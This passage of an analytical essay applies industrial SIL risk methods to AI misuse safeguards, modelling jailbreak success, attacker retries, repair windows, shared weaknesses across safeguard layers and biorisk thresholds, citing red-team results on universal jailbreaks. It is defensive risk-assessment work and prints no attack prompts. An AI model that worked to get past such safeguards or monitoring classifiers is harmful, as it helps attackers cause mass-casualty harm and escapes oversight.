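For a model with open weights, PB may be the only class a developer can justify. Righetti's schedule relies on a company being able to tighten access if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. P would have to cover every tool anyone builds on those copies for as long as the copies are in use.

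## Whether safeguards against misuse fail as safety systems do

Once a team has chosen its classes, the risk graph gives a SIL, which limits how often the safeguard may fail. In the invented example with 18 added deaths a year, the limit was one failure in 300, or SIL 2. A pressure trip can meet such a limit because its chance of failing is fairly stable and engineers know how to estimate it. But people deliberately make an AI model's safeguard fail, and they can share their methods with each other.

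### What a PFD takes for granted

Engineers calculate a trip's PFD from how often hidden faults appear and how long they stay hidden. If faults appear at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every τ hours finds and repairs them, a fault lasts half the test interval on average. For a single chain of parts:

PFD ≈ λτ / 2

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) applies this to a valve that must open to let gas reach a flare. With hypothetical but realistic failure rates, the sensor, controller and valve together develop 4.1 hidden faults per million hours, or about one every 28 years. Testing them every 2,439 hours (roughly 100 days) gives a PFD of 0.005.

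Strictly speaking, 0.005 is the share of time during which the system is out of order. It equals the share of demands that fail only under certain assumptions:

- Demands arrive whatever the state of the system. The pressure doesn't wait for the sensor to break before it rises.
- Failures are mostly random, so that experience with many similar parts gives a usable rate.
- One failure teaches the next demand nothing. A pressure surge that gets past a stuck valve doesn't help the next surge.

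Misuse breaks all of these assumptions. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest counting a trip's successful responses to real demands as tests, because each one shows the owner that the trip works. When a safeguard against misuse successfully refuses a request, however, it also helps the attacker by revealing which approach to drop.

The IEC's 1997 text defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its functions "under all the stated conditions within a stated period of time". An attacker looks for conditions that the developer didn't state.

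### Trying again, and copying what worked

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard lets a harmful request through one time in 300, independently on each try. An attacker who tries 300 times gets through at least once with probability:

1 − (299/300)^300 ≈ 63%

To keep an attacker's chance of success over 300 tries down to one in 300, the safeguard could let through only about one try in 90,000, which is in SIL 4. For 1,000 tries, the chance per try would have to be below 0.00001, the lowest PFD that can be claimed for a single system under IEC 61508. Limiting the number of tries is easier. If each try has a one-in-300 chance of success and the developer bans an account after 20 suspicious requests, the attacker has about a 6% chance of succeeding before needing a new account.

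In practice, the outcomes of repeated tries are correlated. A request that the safeguard has refused will often fail again in the same form, so 300 identical tries may be little better than one. But a method that has bypassed the safeguard once will usually work again. Suppose an attack needs answers to 50 harmful requests. If each try has an independent 1 in 300 chance of success, the attacker needs about 15,000 tries on average. If the method that gets the first answer also works for the other requests, about 350 tries are enough, and a second attacker who copies the method needs only 50.

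A known way past a safeguard is a systematic failure, like trip software that misreads every pressure above a certain limit. Anyone who knows about it can use it until the developer fixes it. According to IEC's 1997 text, engineers may be able to estimate the average rate of systematic failures, but the distribution of those failures can be hard to predict. For a safeguard under attack, the distribution matters more than the average, because attackers can concentrate on the places where the safeguard fails.

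Testers have measured how much the failure rate depends on who chooses the requests. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test by FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, which ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. On one model, the random search found 18 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided search found 231. If each was a separate attack, the success rates were 1.8% and 46%. Both rates are for the same safeguard, and neither is its PFD. Someone who obtained a list of the successful attacks would do better than 46%.

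### Openings, and attackers who wait for them

A known way past a safeguard works until the developer repairs it, so a developer could describe its safeguard as engineers describe a trip, by the share of time it is out of order. Suppose, again for illustration, that a safeguard is open four times a year, for nine days each time. It is then down for 36 days, or about 10% of the year, so an attempt at a random moment has about a 10% chance of finding it open. That is at the weakest edge of SIL 1. Hidden faults in the flare system last much longer, about 51 days on average, but they happen once in 28 years instead of four times a year. Reaching one failure in 300 would require cutting the safeguard's downtime to 1.2 days a year, which would give the developer about seven hours to repair each opening.

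That calculation only covers attackers who strike at random. If half of all attempts wait for an opening, the share that gets through is:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%

Repairing each opening twice as fast would only lower this to about 52%, because attackers who wait for an opening would still find one. Informed attackers had the same effect in the building that people occupied 1% of the time. However quickly the developer made repairs, it could meet a limit of one in 300 only if fewer than one attempt in 300 came from someone who waits.

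The 55% is too high if attackers give up early. If the openings are evenly spaced and an attacker will wait no more than 30 days, the chance of finding one is about 43%. The 55% is also too high if attackers need more than nine days of access. Someone who needs a model's advice through months of failed laboratory work can't get it all in one opening, but someone who needs only a set of written instructions can save them and needs no further access.

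The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, points out that a developer can't patch a model with open weights. Any way around such a model's safeguards therefore keeps working permanently.

### What counts as one demand

Demands on a misuse safeguard are much harder to count than demands on a pressure trip. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes testers at the lab sending thousands of automated requests to get a single answer, which could count as one demand or thousands.

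The choice changes the requirement. The earlier example had 0.4 attempts a year, of which one in 300 could get past the safeguard, or about 0.0013 a year. The table assumes, for illustration, that each attempt involves 5,000 requests.

| Unit | Demands per year | Highest tolerable failure rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| attempt | 0.4 | 1 in 300 attempts | SIL 2 |
| request | 2,000 | 1 in 1.5 million requests | stricter than any PFD IEC lets one system claim |
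| hour of operation | not needed | 0.00000015 per hour | SIL 2 |

The middle row counts a single answered request as a complete failure, which is far too strict if the attacker needs hundreds of answers. Attempts are still the better unit, but developers mostly measure the share of requests that a safeguard blocks. Comparing that share with a limit of one attempt in 300 requires knowing how many requests an attempt takes and how much one success helps with the next.

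The last row uses the measure for demands that come more than once a year. Lundteigen and colleagues explain that at such rates a demand soon follows any failure, so the accident rate equals the failure rate regardless of the number of demands. In their flare example, raising the demand rate from 2 to 20 a year moves the PFD requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3 but leaves the requirement per hour unchanged. IEC 61511 allows either measure for frequent demands and gives no advice on which to use.

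For misuse, this has the odd result that more attackers can loosen the requirement. The larger case in the earlier example, with ten times as many threat actors, had a PFD requirement of one in 3,000, or SIL 3. Measured per hour, as it strictly should be, the requirement is the same 0.00000015 as before, or SIL 2. Adding attackers beyond this point doesn't change it.

The per-hour measure also assumes that one failure leads to one accident. Four openings a year amount to 0.00046 failures an hour, about 46 times the maximum for SIL 1, the least demanding level. If four attempts a year come at random, only about one in ten nine-day openings coincides with an attempt, so the failure rate overstates the harm. If attackers wait for an opening, several may use the same one, since a jailbreak can keep working after its first use, unlike a vessel that can burst only once. The rate then understates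 the harm.

An older definition of low demand mode, which IEC's online dictionary Electropedia reproduces, also required demands to come no more than twice as often as the owner's tests. This gives the owner a reasonable chance of finding a fault before a demand exposes it. A public AI model receives requests all day from people looking for weaknesses, so its developer would have to test almost continuously to keep up.

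### What testers have found

Testers have published results on how much effort it takes to get past safeguards, what share of requests safeguards block and, much more rarely, how long repairs take, but none of these is a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its report, which covers models released up to October 2025. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, to more than seven hours. This 40-fold increase can't be read as a gain of 1.6 SILs, because each SIL is a tenfold change in failure probability, not in an attacker's effort. Needing seven hours won't stop an expert who is prepared to spend weeks on an attack, but the same safeguards may well stop a novice, who the institute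 expects would need far longer.

The institute also found that safeguards were often much easier to get past outside biological misuse, and that some models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. An engineer assigns a SIL to one safety function, such as closing a particular valve on high pressure. A developer would likewise need a separate figure for each kind of misuse, and the PFD is 1 for any kind that the safeguards don't cover.

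Later results vary more between developers. In 2026, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that testers including the institute spent thousands of hours on that model's safeguards before its release in June without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually, and doubts that any developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

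FAR.AI's tests in July show a similar spread. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on one model and $278 on another, but FAR.AI found none on the remaining two after spending more than $14,200. The attacks were not a random sample of what attackers will try, because FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and left out the more complex and expensive ones. The lack of successes in 1,500 attacks therefore does not put the failure rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, as it would for a random sample. FAR.AI also warns that withstanding these attacks does not certify a model as secure.

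OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that it used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It plans to continue automated testing while the model is in use. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, applies a fix and tests again.

When a scheduled test at a plant finds a worn valve, the plant replaces it and knows the new valve's condition, whereas repairing a safeguard fixes the reported weakness and leaves the unreported ones. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, and the institute couldn't verify the final version.

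Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the best-documented repair. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. On 12 June, three days after release, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone. Before access returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the remaining cases may yield information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests.

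The 99% figure measures how well the repair works against one known technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one. The 19 days are how long the model was unavailable, not how long the weakness could be exploited, since nobody could use the model during the repair. Anthropic also disputes that the weakness was serious, because several less capable models could find the same software flaws. There is therefore little public data on typical repair times, and the nine days used above are a guess.

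Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much skill and how many retries it needs, and how easily someone could get hold of it. The last two matter most for the calculations above. A jailbreak that works on the first try and is posted on a public site lets nearly everyone bypass the safeguard at once, while one that needs an expert and hundreds of retries does not, and a PFD would average the two cases.

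### Effort in place of a failure probability

Clymer and colleagues avoid the PFD altogether. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given use, starts from the time an attacker loses to the safeguards. The paper describes a hypothetical developer that proceeds as follows:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker on a particular route would ask.
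2. Paid testers try to get useful answers with the safeguards switched on. They are more skilled than the novices the case is about, and they have at least the same resources.
3. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unprotected model, and plots the requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent.
4. Testers learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time it takes to get a new account, which a separate team has measured.
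The uplift model described earlier then turns the extra time into a lower chance of success and counts only the increase over the chance with no model. (The paper's formula for the risk with no model prints the curve for the unprotected model. This must be a slip, since a safeguarded model would then appear to lower risk below what it was before anyone released it.)

Suppose the attackers in the earlier example spend 100 days on an attempt. Each day adds 0.01 percentage points to their chance of success without the model and 0.05 points with the unprotected model, which gives the 1% and 5% used before. These figures and the straight-line growth are invented.

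| Effect of the safeguard | Useful days out of 100 | Chance of success | Added by the model | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 5% | 4 points | 1 |
| attackers lose one day, once | 99 | 4.95% | 3.95 points | 1.01 |
| one day's requests take two days | 50 | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 2.7 |
| one day's requests take four days | 25 | 1.25% | 0.25 points | 16 |
| one day's requests take five days | 20 | 1% | 0 | unlimited |

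A universal jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find corresponds roughly to the second row, where the safeguard achieves almost nothing. The third row shows what quick repair can add. If the developer closes every jailbreak within a day, as Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer tries to do, and each new one takes another day to find, the attacker has to repeat that work daily and the added risk falls by more than 60%. A PFD describes the last row worst. Every attacker eventually gets past the safeguard, so its PFD per attempt is 100%, yet the model adds no risk because using it is no faster than doing without.

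(For longer delays, the calculation gives attackers a lower chance than they would have with no model. Real attackers would presumably stop using it, so the added risk should never go below zero.)

This approach fixes several of the problems above. It treats retries as hours of work instead of independent draws. Thousands of requests matter only for the time they take, so the attempt can remain the unit for W. A systematic failure appears as time that attackers spend once, not on every attempt. The result can still enter the graph's arithmetic as a risk reduction factor, but that factor applies only to a particular kind of attacker on a particular route.

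Averages still hide the attackers for whom the safeguard does nothing. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a reliable ready-made jailbreak. Even if the safeguard stops everyone else from gaining anything, the model adds 0.4 points on average, and the risk reduction factor can't exceed 10. A factor of 300 requires that no more than one attacker in 300 have such a jailbreak. This share is in effect a probability of failure on demand (PFD), and someone who posts a universal jailbreak online can raise it from near zero to near one overnight.

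Clymer and colleagues plan for that event with the simulation described earlier, in which the safeguards collapse and the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attackers need time to make progress. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their spacing, and the uplift model assumes that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year. Attackers who wait for an opening violate all of these assumptions. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false and argue that developers can make them conservative. For timing, the conservative assumption is that every attempt falls within an opening, which would give the safeguard almost no credit.

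Whether the hypothetical developer's one-month limit for repairs is safe also depends on how strict the target is. In the 100-day example, a single 30-day opening each year would let the average attempt gain 4 × 30/365 = 0.33 points, even if no attacker waited for the opening. That is about 25 times what a risk reduction factor of 300 allows. The one-month limit is safe in the paper's example because of the inputs and threshold chosen there. Clymer and colleagues call the limit an arbitrary stand-in, and they leave open how to handle attacks that need only a few requests or a few days.

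### Layers that share a weakness

Developers use several layers of safeguards, partly so that one failure isn't enough. FAR.AI credits the two models that held up with several independent layers that an attacker would have to defeat at the same time. The benefit depends heavily on the word "independent". Suppose a model has three layers and each misses one attempt in 20. If the misses are unrelated, one attempt in 8,000 gets past all three, which is SIL 3. If a tenth of each layer's misses come from a weakness that all three share, the figure becomes:

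0.05 × 0.1 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051

About one attempt in 200 now gets through, which is 40 times the earlier rate and corresponds to SIL 2. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference. The shared weakness has the same effect as the shared pressure sensor, except that attackers will look for it.

In practice, the safeguards are likely to share weaknesses. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer trains the assistant and the classifiers that screen it on the same reported jailbreaks, so none of them has been trained on unreported attacks. The safeguards also depend on one another, because the developer learns of new jailbreaks partly from the classifier that checks the model's answers. If that classifier misses an attack, three safeguards can fail together, since the classifier doesn't block the answer, the account collects no suspicious incidents that would lead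 to a ban, and the developer may not learn that there is a jailbreak to fix.

The safety case handles part of this well. Its testers attack the combined system, so the time they need already reflects any shared weakness they find, and nobody has to multiply the layers' failure rates. Testers lose time to bans only when the safeguards would have flagged them, so the safety case doesn't assume that bans slow an attack the safeguards miss.

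Repairs are harder to credit correctly. Testers submit their successful answers for grading, so the developer sees every jailbreak they find, but a real attacker doesn't report theirs. The developer should therefore credit quick repair only for jailbreaks that its monitoring, its reward scheme or a public report would have revealed. The others stay open for an unknown length of time, and the one-month limit starts only when somebody notices them.

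## What level of misuse risk the graph could be calibrated to

Every SIL calculated for an AI safeguard so far depends on an invented tolerable risk, usually 0.06 added deaths a year. Making that limit a hundred times looser would put the main example below SIL 1, and making it a hundred times stricter would put it in SIL 4. A hundredfold uncertainty about attempts produced the same spread. The attackers and the model are the same under either limit, so someone has to choose the limit before the graph's output means anything.

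### Where industry gets its figure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how regulators in other industries decide what risk to accept. Some look at the risks people already take, for example by driving. Most seem to copy a limit from another industry or country. A few weigh costs against benefits. Shipping regulators, notably, borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and used company revenue to measure benefit.

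The limits come in two main kinds. An individual limit caps the chance that any one person dies, and many regulators set it at one in a million a year. A societal limit caps how often an accident may kill many people at once, and regulators disagree widely on it. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequencies in the review range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

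Regulators often set an upper and a lower limit on risk. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British nuclear regulators, for example, set the upper limit for a member of the public at a one in 10,000 chance of death a year and the lower limit at one in a million.

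Wass expresses the ALARP test in money. Under his calibration, a SIL 1 trip leaves 0.0002 expected deaths over a plant's 20-year life. The British regulator values preventing a death at £1 million or more, and at £10 million for high-hazard processes. Even at the higher figure, removing most of that risk is worth only about £2,000. SIL 2 would cost far more, so the company can stop at SIL 1.

Companies usually start from a regulator's limit and add their own choices. For the vessel, these included the mid-range target and the count of 100 hazards, which set the calibration factor D. An AI developer would need a starting limit, a target within it and a number to divide the target by, and so far it has none of these.

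### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues want limits on the likelihood and severity of harm from frontier AI, which they call risk thresholds. For example, one threshold might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They don't propose values for X and Y and would prefer regulators to choose them, because the harm falls mostly on people outside the company.

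Their best argument for a limit is that once a company has built a model, it has every reason to find the risk acceptable, and a number fixed in advance makes that harder. But the number also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate. This helps less than it might, because small biases compound when the estimates are multiplied. If each of five assessors puts the probability of their stage 20% too low, the product is 67% too low.

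For now, they advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to decide which capabilities call for which safeguards, and then to act on capability tests, whose results are less uncertain. They also point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about malicious actors. On the risk graph, companies therefore have better evidence about how AI changes P, and governments have better evidence about W.

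Later proposals come closer to the graph's format. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests sorting systems into tiers by expected harm and assigning specific mitigations to each tier, much as each SIL has its own requirements. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

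A risk limit for AI would also have to specify its unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe if "probability" means the chance of harm in one interaction, and dangerous if it means the chance of any harm in a year. If people hold a billion conversations a day with a model, and each has a one in a billion chance of leading to harm, the result is an average of 365 harms a year. Since W is a yearly rate, the graph needs a yearly limit.

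### The EU Code and the missing numbers

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) covers the most advanced models. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

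The criteria are risk tiers, which companies must define in advance, make measurable and express in terms of model capabilities, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A tier can therefore satisfy the Code without specifying a tolerable level of harm. Companies must also estimate the risk, but they may do so in words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Code's example of a quantitative estimate, "X-Y%" multiplied by "X-Y EUR damage", which has letters in place of numbers.

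The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and attackers who get around the safeguards. On a risk graph, a tenfold margin would add one SIL. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave the margin out.

As of October 2026, no developer or regulator appears to have published a numerical limit on the yearly probability or expected amount of misuse harm. Ziosi and colleagues found in April that developers mostly judge acceptability by capability thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company's framework scored 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it. The figures in California's SB-53, 50 deaths and $1 billion, describe how severe an event must be, not how often it may happen. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year, but this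 is a non-binding researchers' benchmark.

Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The commitment lets them define the thresholds by capabilities, so a company can keep it without stating a probability.

### A worked case: the chance of a human-caused epidemic

The best available numbers for trying out a limit come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions. The table gives the experts' medians.

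| Condition | Chance in the year | Added to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3% | – |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points |
| the same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

Compared with each other, the last two rows imply that the protective measures would cut the added risk from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a factor of 9.5, which falls just short of SIL 1. Comparing the 0.4% with the 1.5% would give a factor of 12, but those two forecasts are for different scenarios.

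Even 9.5 probably overstates the effect of the AI safeguards. The package includes a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders, and this law would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If it lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points, and the factor would be less than 5. The medians are also only a rough guide, since the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the experts' individual differences.

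Another problem is that one of the conditions had already been met. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the test in April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore put the 2028 risk at 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel for the institute later that year, its median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the panel saw the disappointing results of the laboratory trial. People asked to imagine a test score may picture an AI that is also better at everything else, so the extra 1.2 percentage points probably overstate the added risk from the models that first achieved the score.

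The later panel put the chance at 0.7% if a new trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, which is 0.4 percentage points above its first median. The panel's definition of "human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, which a safeguard against deliberate misuse might not prevent.

### Borrowed limits give opposite answers

The next table applies limits from other industries to the added 1.2 points. It counts each epidemic as 100,000 deaths, the lowest number that qualifies. The Dutch societal limit has its own formula. The other societal limits apply to smaller accidents, so the table extends them by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare.

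| Source of the limit | Highest yearly chance of 100,000 deaths | Risk reduction factor needed | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| individual limit of one in a million, applied to 8 billion people | 8% | none | none |
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1 in a million | 12,000 | 4 |
| British single industrial activity | 1 in 10 million | 120,000 | beyond 4 |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 100 billion | 1.2 billion | beyond 4 |
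| Dutch nuclear industry | 1 in 10 trillion | 120 billion | beyond 4 |

The individual limit would let a developer release the model with no safeguard, because a one in a million annual chance of death for everybody on Earth amounts to 8,000 deaths a year. Regulators designed that limit for people living near a hazard, not for all of humanity. The societal limits are too strict, because they apply to single installations or activities that benefit a limited number of people, whereas a leading AI model may benefit hundreds of millions. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a looser limit. They also think AI may have no comparable industry to copy a limit from, which would leave cost-benefit analysis as the way to set one. They warn that using company revenue to measure the benefits may leave out some of them, such as scientific discoveries.

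A regulator could instead start from a SIL and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A SIL 2 safeguard that worked as specified would leave an added yearly chance of between one in 8,300 and one in 83,000, or 12 to 1.2 expected deaths a year. Raising the risk reduction factor from 1,000 to 10,000 would prevent about 1.1 expected deaths a year, which is worth £11 million a year at the British figure for high-hazard processes. Wass's company could stop at SIL 1 because the next step was worth only £2,000. A large AI developer could afford £11 million, so the ALARP test would push it towards SIL 4 if anyone knew how to build such a safeguard.

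### Classes for mass casualties

In the calibrated example for chemical plants, the top class of C starts above one expected death. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a severity scale with steps such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100, up to 10 million. A team could add such classes to the graph, so that each tenfold increase in deaths would raise the required SIL by one.

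The highest SIL is 4. If the first class above one death calls for SIL 1, the class from 100,000 to a million deaths is five steps higher and would call for SIL 6. The graph can then only return "b", meaning that a single protective system is not enough. This is a reasonable result for an epidemic, since it points towards measures outside the model, such as screening DNA orders.

The alternative is to raise all the boundaries together, as in the earlier example of an attack that killed 1,000 people. If T is the tolerable number of deaths a year from one hazard and s is the number by which the team multiplies the boundaries, then:

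D = 1,000 × T / s

With s at 100,000 and an arbitrary T of one death a year, D is 0.01 and W3 runs from 1% to 10% a year, which includes the forecast of 1.2 points. That forecast counts only epidemics that happen, so F and P both take their higher classes. The branch CC, FB, PB, W3 gives SIL 4. Multiplying the forecast by s gives 1,200 deaths a year, and dividing that by T gives a factor of 1,200, or SIL 3. The graph is therefore one band too strict, as it was for the vessel.

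Rescaling this far makes the bottom of the graph useless. An attack that kills 900 people would fall into class CA, which plant engineers use for minor injuries. A team would need separate graphs for attacks of different sizes, each with its own D, and the combined risk from all of them would have to stay within the tolerable total.

The team also has to decide whether one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. Under the Dutch nuclear formula, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be 100 times as rare, so each higher consequence class would raise the required SIL by two levels instead of one. This is a moral choice more than a technical one. A team that builds the extra weight on large accidents into the classes shouldn't add it again when it sets T.

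### Harm that comes mostly from the worst events

The 100,000 deaths in the worked case are a minimum. Righetti expects about 2.5 million deaths from an epidemic that a lone attacker starts. At that size, a 1.2-percentage-point increase in probability means 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reducing that to a tolerable one death a year takes a risk reduction factor of 30,000 instead of 1,200, which moves the result from SIL 3 to SIL 4.

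The average may depend on a few extreme cases. Suppose nine epidemics in ten kill 100,000 people and the tenth kills 10 million. The mean is 1.09 million, and the tenth epidemic accounts for 92% of the expected deaths. As the earlier calculation for rare epidemics showed, decades without such an epidemic would do little to correct a wrong estimate.

A regulator could set a separate limit for each size of event, as many do for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many. For example, it might allow an added chance of one in 10,000 a year for epidemics above 100,000 deaths and one in a million for those above 10 million. With the invented split above, the added chances are 1.2% and 0.12%, which must be reduced by factors of 120 and 1,200. The SIL depends on the larger factor, which comes from the rarer events. This method doesn't require agreement on the average number of deaths,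 but it does require a separate estimate of the probability of the rarest events, which has the least evidence behind it.

Disagreement among forecasters creates a similar problem. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that covers more than two SILs. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the trial results and each other's answers. A median also doesn't reflect how far the highest answers are from the rest. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 1.09%. Someone who thinks the tenth forecaster has a one in ten chance of being right should use the mean. This is a good reason to add a safety margin like the Code's when the input is a median.

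### One allowance and several developers

A limit for society would have to be divided among developers, just as the site's limit was divided among its hazards. If society would tolerate a total of one added death a year from AI-enabled epidemics, and ten developers offer models that could each add the same risk, each developer's share is 0.1 deaths a year. The required factor then rises from 1,200 to 12,000, which raises the requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 4. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar case in American space launches, where regulators replaced a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

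Only a regulator could divide such an allowance among developers, because a company doesn't know how many others share it. If ten developers had equal shares, an eleventh would reduce each share after the others had already built their safeguards. Dividing the allowance based on market share would avoid penalising small companies, but attackers may not choose models in the same proportions as ordinary customers.

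Attackers can also defeat the whole division. Ten vessels on a site burst independently, but attackers can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguard. If nine of ten equally capable models meet their targets with a factor of 12,000 and the tenth has no safeguard, attackers who know this will use the tenth. The added risk then stays at 1.2 points, the same as if none of the models had met its target.

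The usual way of assigning responsibility doesn't help when several unprotected models are on the market. Koessler and colleagues say that a model should at least pass the legal "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without it. But each developer can answer that the attacker would have used another model. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

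As with rival models, comparing each new model with the last one can hide a rise in the total risk. Suppose each release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. If ten successive models each add 0.09 points, they all pass, and the yearly risk goes from 0.3% to 1.2%. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They find that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. European transport regulators use a similar rule, which allows a new system to add no more risk than the existing one. That rule is safe if the existing system is already tolerable and remains the standard, but neither condition holds for AI.

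The Code partly reflects the argument from substitutes. Commitment 6, which concerns theft and unauthorised access, exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. That makes sense, because a thief gains little from stealing the weaker model. The Code's summary of Commitment 5, on safety mitigations such as misuse safeguards, lists no such exemption, although a similar argument applies. If an open model already gives attackers 0.9 of the 1.2 points, a perfect safeguard on the new model removes only the other 0.3, so the added risk falls by a factor of at most 1.3, whatever the SIL.

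A regulator could handle both problems by keeping two figures. The first would compare the total risk from all AI models with the risk in a fixed year before they were useful to attackers, and society's limit would apply to that total. The second would measure how much each developer's model adds to the total, to help decide who has to do what. If the total is over the limit because of models that nobody can recall, the remaining options are measures such as DNA screening that work whichever model the attacker uses. The experts' forecast of 0.4%, which no single developer's safeguard could have produced, assumed that closed weights and jailbreak protection were required for all frontier models and that screening was required by law in the major economies.
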